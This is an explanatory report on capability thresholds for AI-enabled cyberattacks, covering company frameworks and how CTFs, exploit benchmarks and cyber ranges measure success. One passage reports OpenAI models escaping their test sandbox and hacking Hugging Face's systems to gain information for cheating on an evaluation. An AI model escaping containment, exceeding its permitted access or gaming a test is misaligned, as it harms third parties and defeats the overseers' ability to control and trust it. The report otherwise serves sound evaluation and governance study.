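# Capability thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks and how success rates are measured

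## Capability thresholds and how cyberattack ability is tested

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an AI model commits to stronger safeguards or to restrictions. For cyberattacks, the relevant abilities are finding weaknesses in software, breaking into networks, and stealing data or doing damage once inside. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do some of this work because developers now connect them to tools. A model can run a command on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which compares company policies, places the thresholds at the point where AI makes new cyber hazards feasible or lets existing ones grow in scale.

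### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability threshold has consequences only if a developer has promised to act when a model reaches it, which is usually called an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Testers obtain a result, the developer judges what level of ability it indicates, and that level determines the safeguards.

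OpenAI's policy sets two levels of cyber ability, High and Critical. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at High, and even during development at Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI ran a series of cyber tests on its model GPT-6 Astra and announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk.

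Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than showing that a model has it, but it can still justify action. Most tests are easier than the real-world attacks that worry people, so passing one is weaker evidence of the capability than it seems. The Carnegie Endowment describes a buffer for this purpose, in which safeguards start when tests suggest that the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived.

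By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to make them measurable, which is the difficult part.

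### How an intrusion unfolds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that allows actions the owner never meant to permit. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. Once the software's maintainers learn of a vulnerability, they can write a patch, and the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called the CVE list. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists.

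A cyberattack usually takes more than one exploit. Intruders usually begin with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target. They then gain initial access, often to an unimportant machine where they have few rights. Privilege escalation gives them rights they aren't supposed to have, and lateral movement takes them from that machine to others. The last stage is the objective, which might be stealing a database or controlling the whole network. Other lists divide the sequence further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) has seven stages, including separate ones for establishing a stable presence and for obtaining passwords and other credentials.

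An incident in July 2026 followed this outline closely. During an internal cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escalated their privileges and moved across systems. Their objective was to get information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

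The risk of failure compounds across the stages of an attack chain. If a model clears each of five stages in 90% of tries, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain 59% of the time. At 50% per stage, that falls to 3%. Real stages are not independent, and a model can often back up and try another route, so these figures don't predict actual completion rates. But they show why a good score on one stage is weak evidence of full-chain completion, meaning a trial in which the model carries out every step through to the final objective.

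### Four kinds of test

The oldest and most artificial kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which security professionals also play as a sport. Someone builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. A model succeeds if it produces the flag, so a program can score the attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its CTFs by the skill they demand. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

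This artificiality limits what CTFs can measure. A real company network may hold thousands of machines, and the attacker has to work out which are worth attacking. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical CTF presents a single machine or a handful. Puzzle sets also become too easy as models improve. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two CTF collections that had become too easy and a third that was still too hard, so none of the three gave much evidence of whether the new models had improved. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his firm had concluded by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and so has some interest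 in that verdict, but AISI has found the same problem with its own tasks.

A second kind of test asks the model to build an exploit for a vulnerability that somebody has already found in real software. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 such tasks. Each gives the model the vulnerable code, a written description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and an environment to work in.

Tests of cyberattack ability define success differently. In CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 vulnerabilities, an attempt succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw, even if the input only crashes the program. CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, uses a program to check for visible effects on the target, such as a new file on the server or an altered database (*AXE*, 2026). *ExploitBench* (2026) gives credit for partial progress. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*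 (2026) describes its scale, which runs from reaching the flawed code, through crashes and intermediate footholds, to running code of the attacker's choice. A 40% score could therefore mean crashes in one test and full control in another. All of these tests also share a limit identified in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026): they cover individual vulnerabilities and leave out most of the attack process.

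A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Evaluators score the model by the number of steps it completes or by the share of attempts in which it finishes the attack, and these scores can differ widely. On a 32-step corporate network that AISI calls "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps but finished the attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result could not establish whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

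In the fourth kind of test, the model looks for zero-days, vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, in software that people actually use. Preferably, it also produces a working exploit as proof. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes how the model found and exploited several zero-days in widely deployed software and in mobile systems. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in deployed products. Success in this kind of test is strong evidence of ability because the software is real. Failure is harder to interpret because real software, unlike a CTF challenge, may contain no exploitable flaw, and a failed trial then reveals nothing about the model.

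These tests can be ordered only roughly by realism, because a range covers a whole attack on an artificial network, while a discovery test covers one part of an attack on a real product. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore separates end-to-end intrusion from discovery and exploitation when it assigns tests to levels of ability.

### What goes into a trial

All four kinds produce their numbers from trials. A trial is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from a fresh start and under fixed conditions. Testers also call it a run or an attempt. The success rate is the probability that a trial reaches the stated objective. Testers estimate it by dividing successes by trials, and the result depends on the conditions they set.

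One condition is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Rodriguez and colleagues used a simple one. A controller program passes the task description to the model. The model replies with a command, the controller runs it in the test environment, and the output goes back to the model along with the history so far. The loop ends when the flag appears or the model has used 30 commands. A model that needed 31 commands would fail, but it might pass with a less restrictive harness. This is why testers work on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability.

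Success rates also depend on the token budget, the amount of text a model may process and produce in one trial, counted in word fragments called tokens. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing this budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explains that it caps one suite of narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models across years, and that this cap and a simple harness artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, rates are too high for AISI to calculate the trend it wants to follow. On one of the longest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt only when the cap was removed. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would keep rising with a larger budget.

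Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Commercial models refuse many requests for help with attacks, and a refusal would count as a failure even if the model had the skill. AISI therefore tested the models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with their cyber safeguards disabled, and warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. This is the right setting for a capability threshold, which is meant to establish how much protection a model needs, regardless of the protection it already has. It also covers the worst case, in which someone obtains a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Carnegie Endowment notes that anyone with the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.

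### An early example: Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google DeepMind reported the results of its 2025 test of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways, as the share of challenges solved and as the share of runs that succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Experts sorted the challenges by difficulty. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the model solved 2 of 2 "strawman" tasks (which check little more than the ability to follow instructions), 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium and 0 of 12 hard, for a total of 12 of 50, or 24%. The same version also reports 209 successes in 1,270 runs, or 16%.

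The first percentage measures breadth, the share of challenges the model solved. A single successful run was evidently enough to count, because the paper's list of solved tasks includes one with a success rate of 5%. The second percentage measures reliability, the share of runs that succeeded. There were 1,270 runs over 50 challenges, or about 25 per challenge on average. If a model completes a task 5% of the time, it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 runs, but only a 23% chance in 5. Testers can therefore raise the count of solved challenges by running more trials, with no change in the model.

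The run-based figure has its own weakness because it depends on the mix of tasks. Success rates for the solved tasks on the list ranged from 5% to 66%, and most of the 50 challenges had a rate of zero, so 16% describes hardly any of them. The figure also depends on how the testers distributed their runs. If they had run every challenge the same number of times, the overall rate would equal the average of the 50 individual rates. The nine rates on the list add up to 2.79. Even with perfect scores for both strawman tasks and the two easy ones missing from the list, the average would be less than 14%. Either the testers ran the easier challenges more often, or the list and the total come from different sets of runs. The first explanation is plausible because, for the next generation of models, *Gemini 2.5* reports between 10 and 50 attempts per challenge, depending on the suite.

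Even the count of solved challenges is uncertain. Another version of the paper reports 11 solved, including 4 of 8 easy challenges and 1 of 12 hard ones, and this tally matches the March version's own list better than the March tally does. The difference doesn't change the overall verdict, but a threshold set at the first success on a hard task would have been met under one tally and not the other.

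Results also varied by skill. The model solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection and 6.25% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that avoiding detection requires fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands, and typing errors were among the model's most common causes of failure. They judged it incapable of carrying out an end-to-end attack. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for general readers, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is now out of date, as by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range that AISI had built, in every run they completed.

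Turning figures like these into a level of ability depends on three things: what counts as success (a flag, a crash, or control of a whole network), how often it occurs over trials with a stated harness and budget, and how certain the measured rate is. A rate of 5% may come from a single success in twenty trials.

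## How company frameworks word their cyber thresholds

A company decides whether a test result crosses a threshold by comparing it with a sentence or two in its published framework. The wording rarely includes a number, and it varies enough between companies that the same model can cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, defines the High and Critical levels. A model is at High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition names two routes. On one, the model automatically carries out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". On the other, it automatically finds and exploits "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

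A model can reach Critical by the same two routes, but the conditions are stricter. On the exploit route, a model equipped with tools must find zero-days and build working exploits for them without human intervention. These exploits must be "of all severity levels" and must cover "many hardened real-world critical systems". On the attack route, it must devise and carry out novel strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

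At each level, a model needs to meet only one of the two routes to qualify. OpenAI can therefore establish that a model is Critical by demonstrating one route, but it has to exclude both to rule Critical out. The definition of High introduces its routes with the word "including", so a model could in principle qualify by removing the bottlenecks in some third way, whereas the definition of Critical covers only its two routes.

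Most of the difficulty comes from vague qualifiers. Only the word "reasonably" distinguishes the targets on the two attack routes, and OpenAI doesn't list the controls that would turn a reasonably hardened network into a hardened one. "Many" has no denominator, so working exploits in ten systems might count as many if the testers tried twelve systems, but few if they tried a thousand.

Security teams commonly grade vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI presumably uses "all severity levels" to mean severities up to and including critical. The literal reading would be odd, because a model that produced only critical exploits would not meet the threshold. Even on the looser reading, it is unclear whether a model must produce the full range of exploits in each system or only across the whole set of systems.

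"Without human intervention" could exclude almost anything a person does, from choosing the target to restarting a stalled run, except building the tools the definition allows for. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, it paraphrased the exploit route for general readers as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". That condition is weaker, because someone who steps in twice during a long run has intervened but has not guided each step. The paraphrase also leaves out the severity levels. These differences show how much room the original wording leaves for interpretation, though it would be unfair to treat a plain-language summary as a change of policy.

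The word "novel" in the attack route causes the opposite problem, because it may exclude serious attacks. Many real intrusions use familiar methods, and a model that flawlessly carried out a familiar plan against a hardened bank might not count as having devised a novel strategy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, contains a second set of definitions. Its top cyber tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. The tier below repeats the High wording and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it, so this definition covers who benefits as well as what the model can do. The examples for this tier include consistency in operations, the closest either document comes to a success rate.

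OpenAI calls these tiers "measurable thresholds" and says it decides in advance what level of performance on its automated evaluations would indicate that a model may have reached one. The document does not give those levels.

The 2025 wording still applied in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the Critical definition nearly word for word on August 7. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced that the company would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in, but the September designation still relied on the existing definition.

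### Google DeepMind's single level

Google DeepMind defines its one cyber threshold by a consequence. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI.

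DeepMind's definition of the cyber level doesn't specify an attacker or a scenario, while its equivalent level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources and a set of reference scenarios. In the cyber version, uplift is "sufficient" if it produces severe harm, but the framework doesn't put a figure on "severe".

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower grade, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but less than severe. DeepMind created one for weapons and another for AI systems that might undermine human control, but none for cyber. It also sets "alert thresholds" below its main levels, which a model should trigger before reaching those levels. These thresholds can draw on test results and expert opinion. They serve as the buffer described earlier, but DeepMind does not publish their values.

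When DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk from a model that has reached a threshold is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is as capable and has few safeguards. DeepMind therefore measures whether a model has reached the threshold against a baseline without generative AI, and can then take rivals' models into account when deciding whether to release it. This is defensible as economics, but an outsider can't tell what protection will follow just from knowing that a model has reached the threshold.

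### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's main safety policy has never had a settled cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a concern, but said the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, version 3.0 dropped the cyber category in February 2026 without resolving either, although the company continued to test for cyber ability.

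Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3, Anthropic (2026) describes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention restoring a cyber threshold. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports and governance.

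Anthropic's voluntary policy, the document most comparisons of companies use, has no cyber threshold. As California law requires, Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence.

### Ability, uplift and harm

Company thresholds mix three kinds of condition: what the model can do, how much it helps an attacker, and how much harm would follow. The table sorts the main thresholds by these conditions. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it uses the wording in force in January 2026.

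| Threshold | What a model must do to cross it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Ability |
| OpenAI Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or attack hardened targets with novel strategies, unaided | Ability |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Automate the full compromise of a company-sized network protected to best-practice standards | Ability |
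| Meta Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders patch them | Ability |
| Meta Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Harm |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Microsoft High | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Uplift |
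| Microsoft Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert group defeat hardened targets in new ways | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Uplift and harm |

This sorting is open to dispute. The industry comparison discussed below labels DeepMind's level a capability threshold, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* classes it as based on outcome and uplift. The second label fits the wording better because DeepMind's sentence doesn't describe a task that a model could pass or fail.

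A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without meeting DeepMind's. Suppose a model can break into hardened networks by itself, but each attempt costs far more than an attacker could hope to gain. It meets OpenAI's definition, which has no condition about cost. But hardly anyone would use it for crime, so the additional expected harm might never become severe, in which case DeepMind's level would not apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes the same point about OpenAI's lower level, High.

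A model might be unable to complete an attack alone but still make tens of thousands of mediocre criminals somewhat quicker and more successful. Expected harm could then rise steeply, which is what DeepMind's level is meant to capture. But neither of OpenAI's two routes to High clearly covers such a model, because it automates nothing from end to end. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automated their work.

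Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. DeepMind compares having the model with having no generative AI, while Amazon counts only uplift beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide. Amazon's threshold therefore gets harder to reach as freely downloadable models improve, but DeepMind's doesn't. A new model that only matched the free ones could count as dangerous uplift for DeepMind and as none for Amazon. DeepMind's baseline has a practical drawback, because attackers and test subjects who work without AI get harder to find every year.

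### Where the industry agrees

The table's entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026). The Forum is an industry body of AI developers and based the report on discussions among its members' experts, so the report is the companies' own account of how far they agree.

The Forum's members agree on two scenarios: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that completes attacks end to end without human involvement. Nearly all members also treat the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. The report covers expert attackers much less because the frameworks mostly do too, although the Forum accepts that such groups may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it does address expert attackers.

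The members have left more questions open than they have settled. Several frameworks call for uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what those words mean. There is little agreement on what counts as best-practice security in a target. It is also unclear how performance on a test translates into risk.

The Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, because no single evaluation can establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests checking whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and autonomously attacking a hardened target. But it adds that it is too early in the field's development to specify which combination of results is enough.

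One of its methods, the controlled trial, is especially relevant to uplift thresholds. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. The CTFs, exploit tasks, ranges and zero-day searches described earlier have no comparison group. They measure what a model does by itself, so a company with an uplift threshold has to infer how much a person would gain from using it.

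The Forum also lists public benchmarks that its members cite, though it does not claim the list is complete. The only benchmark on the list that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cite is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software rather than whether it can carry out attacks.

The report's comparison presents Anthropic's description of worrying cyber abilities as a threshold, but leaves out the company's acknowledgment that the exact threshold was unclear. The comparison was soon out of date, because Anthropic replaced the policy containing that description with version 3.0 eleven days after the report came out.

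### The few numbers

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included a Medium level for cybersecurity and gave as an example a model that saved skilled operators more than half their time on key tasks. The 2025 version removed the Medium level, along with this numerical test.

The figures that remain in OpenAI's documents set thresholds for the severity of harm, not for the model capability needed to cause it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This closely follows the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53.

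A threshold on ability can be much more specific. The August 2025 text of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers are free to copy, describes a model that could carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model, with good elicitation, can solve offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. The template doesn't bind any company, and METR notes that it doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The template also leaves the choice of challenges open, but an outsider with the tasks and access to the model could run the test and get an answer.

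### What the wording leaves open

None of the thresholds in the table includes a numerical success rate, so it is unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts on AISI's corporate network would count as "automating end-to-end cyber operations". They would if the phrase means that a model can sometimes do it, as would 1 in 100, but they may not if it means that an attacker could rely on the model. OpenAI's Critical level uses "can", which favours the first reading, while its High level refers to scaling, which suggests some reliability. Meta's Cyber 2 requires "reliable" exploitation but gives no percentage. DeepMind's level includes the rate implicitly, because the probability of success is one of the factors in expected harm.

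The definitions also don't fix the number of trials or the budget for each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better harnesses may appear later. That is sensible, but it leaves unclear how much effort a company must make before it can conclude that a model is below the threshold.

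The company also chooses the targets. Testers could pick ten old web servers or ten current mobile phones and describe the results with the same phrase. Meta's Cyber 2 threshold can also become harder to meet over time, because the model has to find the flaw before defenders do. As defenders adopt AI and patch faster, a model whose ability stays the same could fall back below the threshold.

### The argument over vague wording

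The best argument for loose wording is that cybersecurity changes faster than policies do. The Frontier Model Forum observes that today's advanced ability may later be routine defensive practice. A number tied to a particular test also becomes useless once every new model passes that test. Loose wording also lets a company use its judgement to act early. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its security because it found that it could not rule out Critical ability. Under a strict numerical rule, it might have had to wait for a score.

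Thresholds that use numbers can also be ambiguous. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the former in version 3.1.

Supporters of vague thresholds also argue that they resist gaming, but this is true only if somebody other than the developer does the judging. A developer eager to release a model could score just below a published number by using a smaller token budget or a clumsy harness. A company that judges its own model against an undefined word doesn't need to manipulate a test, because it can decide that the uplift was not "significant".

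*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that companies rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot verify, so a developer can apply weaker standards than its competitors while claiming similar commitments, which puts pressure on them to follow. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that broadly welcomes the new version, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's framework gave it the latitude to act early in August, but would also have allowed it to wait.

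Companies could keep their broad definitions and still publish the test, success rate, number of trials and budget they currently use to apply them, revising those details as models improve. OpenAI already sets performance levels before it tests, so it would have a starting point. If it worries that publishing the details would expose sensitive tasks or let others game the tests, it could give them to an independent evaluator instead.

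## What makes a target hardened

Both routes to OpenAI's Critical level involve attacks on "hardened" systems, so a claim that a model has reached that level depends partly on whether its targets were hardened. A hardened target has current patches, sound configuration and working security controls. In December 2026, AISI said results on its hardest range, Zero Energy, supported the Critical rating of two OpenAI models. But the range was missing more than two months of patches, its router was misconfigured, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection.

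Zero Energy was still much better protected than anything AISI had used before. "Hardened" covers several properties that can vary separately, and testers can fix and report each one. Some concern the network's patches, its configuration and the separation between its parts. Others concern the defence during an attack, including detection tools, people or software agents who respond, and whether the attacker has to go unnoticed. The last two are choices about the test, namely whether the builders planted a flaw and where the attacker starts.

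### The two AISI ranges

The Last Ones, which AISI used for its April 2026 results, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the network has four subnets (sections of a network) with around 20 machines. The model has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours.

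Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The model's goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, which it must prove by recovering the stored hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

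### Patches, configuration and separation

How well a network is patched affects what skill a successful attack demonstrates. If the network is missing old updates, a model can break in through a published vulnerability, which shows that it can recognise and exploit a known weakness. On a fully patched network, the model needs either a zero-day or a route that doesn't depend on a software flaw, such as a stolen password or an account with too many rights.

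*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and that Zero Energy's patches dated from before September 2026. At least ten weeks of updates were missing. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up what those updates fixed. A model that exploited one of those flaws without having met it in training still had to discover it, which is impressive. But the same attack would have failed against a company that had installed its updates. The old patches weaken the result only if the models relied on such a flaw, so testers should record which flaws each successful run used.

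Configuration covers who may log in, what rights each account has and which services accept connections. A configuration mistake can leave a fully patched system open to attack. Zero Energy had a single central login system, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security because they worked badly inside the range's nested virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of Windows. The omission is awkward because the test's objective is a login secret. However, Credential Guard does not protect every place where Windows stores login secrets, so it might not have stopped these attacks.

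The separation between parts of a network determines how much an attacker gains from compromising the first machine. In a network without internal boundaries, an attacker who controls one office computer can quickly reach everything else. Zero Energy had three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of them, so rights in one forest don't automatically apply in another.

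Both ranges were small. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems of the kind that accumulate in a working company. AISI acknowledged that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. A range can therefore have strong controls and still be a poor model of a large company, where an attacker might find one neglected server among thousands.

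### Planted flaws

AISI deliberately built an exploitable route into its cyber range The Last Ones. This makes a range easier to score, because the builders know that a solution exists and can measure how far a model gets along it. A success shows that the model can find and follow a route the builders designed.

AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so a success there means the model found a way through that the builders and reviewers had missed. This is closer to what a real attacker has to do. But as with searches for zero-days, a failure may mean only that no route existed. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, it could not have told whether the model was too weak or the network was secure. Later models succeeded, which showed that a route existed. AISI still cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

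AISI reported that the two Astra models did "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. That is probably right, but some of the change may come from the range itself, because the earlier ranges had an easier route that gave models less reason to do research.

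A test range with planted flaws can also have flaws its builders don't know about. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on networks and web applications containing known vulnerabilities. The systems also found valid vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. Testers who check only whether the model reached the objective won't know whether it followed the planned route or found a new one.

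### Where the attacker starts

A test that starts the attacker inside a network leaves out the break-in, which an outside attacker would have to complete first. In The Last Ones, the model starts inside but has no credentials.

In Zero Energy, the models started on a separate machine that could connect to the network, again without credentials, and AISI intended them to compromise the company's outward-facing systems first. The mistake in the router let them skip this stage and reach protected internal services directly, including the domain controllers, which manage the network's accounts. According to AISI, the models effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if somebody had already broken in. This made starting access in the two ranges much more alike than AISI had planned.

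Starting inside the network limits what the Zero Energy successes show. Suppose a model can break in from outside half the time and always succeeds once inside. It would complete the whole attack in about 50% of trials but score 100% on a test that begins inside. Starting inside is still reasonable, because employees do get tricked into giving intruders access and companies need to know what could happen afterwards. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

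Information about a target can help an attacker as much as access to it. Liu and colleagues gave models three levels of help. On their internal networks, the lowest level gave only the address of the entry point, the middle level added a map of the network, and the highest named specific vulnerabilities and gave hints. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 31.7% of these tasks with the least help and 46.3% with more concrete hints. On a separate set of web applications, hints raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. The targets were the same with and without hints, so calling them "hardened" and reporting only the higher figure would considerably overstate what the model could do without hints.

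### Detection, response and stealth

Detection tools may block an action or only raise an alarm, and an alarm helps only if somebody responds. The Last Ones had no defensive tools. Zero Energy had endpoint protection, software on individual machines that looks for malicious activity and can block it, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents. The Astra models' successes therefore show that they could get past automated defences, but not that they could keep going after somebody had noticed them.

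The time an attack takes matters much more when defenders are watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. If a security team could detect and remove an intruder within eight hours, the median run would have been too slow, while the fastest, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, might have succeeded. The comparison is rough because a model may spend hours analysing data or building tools on its own machine, where the defenders can't see it.

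Whether an attack must go unnoticed to count as a success depends on the harm the tester is concerned about. A spy who wants to read a company's research for a year fails if the company finds out in the first week, but a criminal who wants to encrypt its files and demand a ransom needs to stay hidden only until the encryption is done. A single completion rate can't cover both cases, so testers should count runs that reached the objective unnoticed separately from runs that reached it after an alarm.

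Some evaluators test stealth separately. Irregular, for example, has a category of small, well-defined evasion tasks. These tasks show whether a model has evasion skills, but not whether it can stay hidden throughout a long attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash had some of these skills but still could not complete an attack. In a range with no penalty for setting off alarms, a model has no reason to avoid them, so a noisy run is weak evidence that it can't be stealthy.

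In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of CTF challenges and described AISI's plans to build ranges with defensive tools. In April 2026, AISI said that future work would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy fulfilled only part of that plan.

### Results on the two ranges

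The table gives the number of full-chain completions on each range. The zeros for The Last Ones follow from AISI's statement that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's two posts on that range give token limits rather than times or costs.

| Range | Model | Completions | Effort per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | Up to 10 million tokens |
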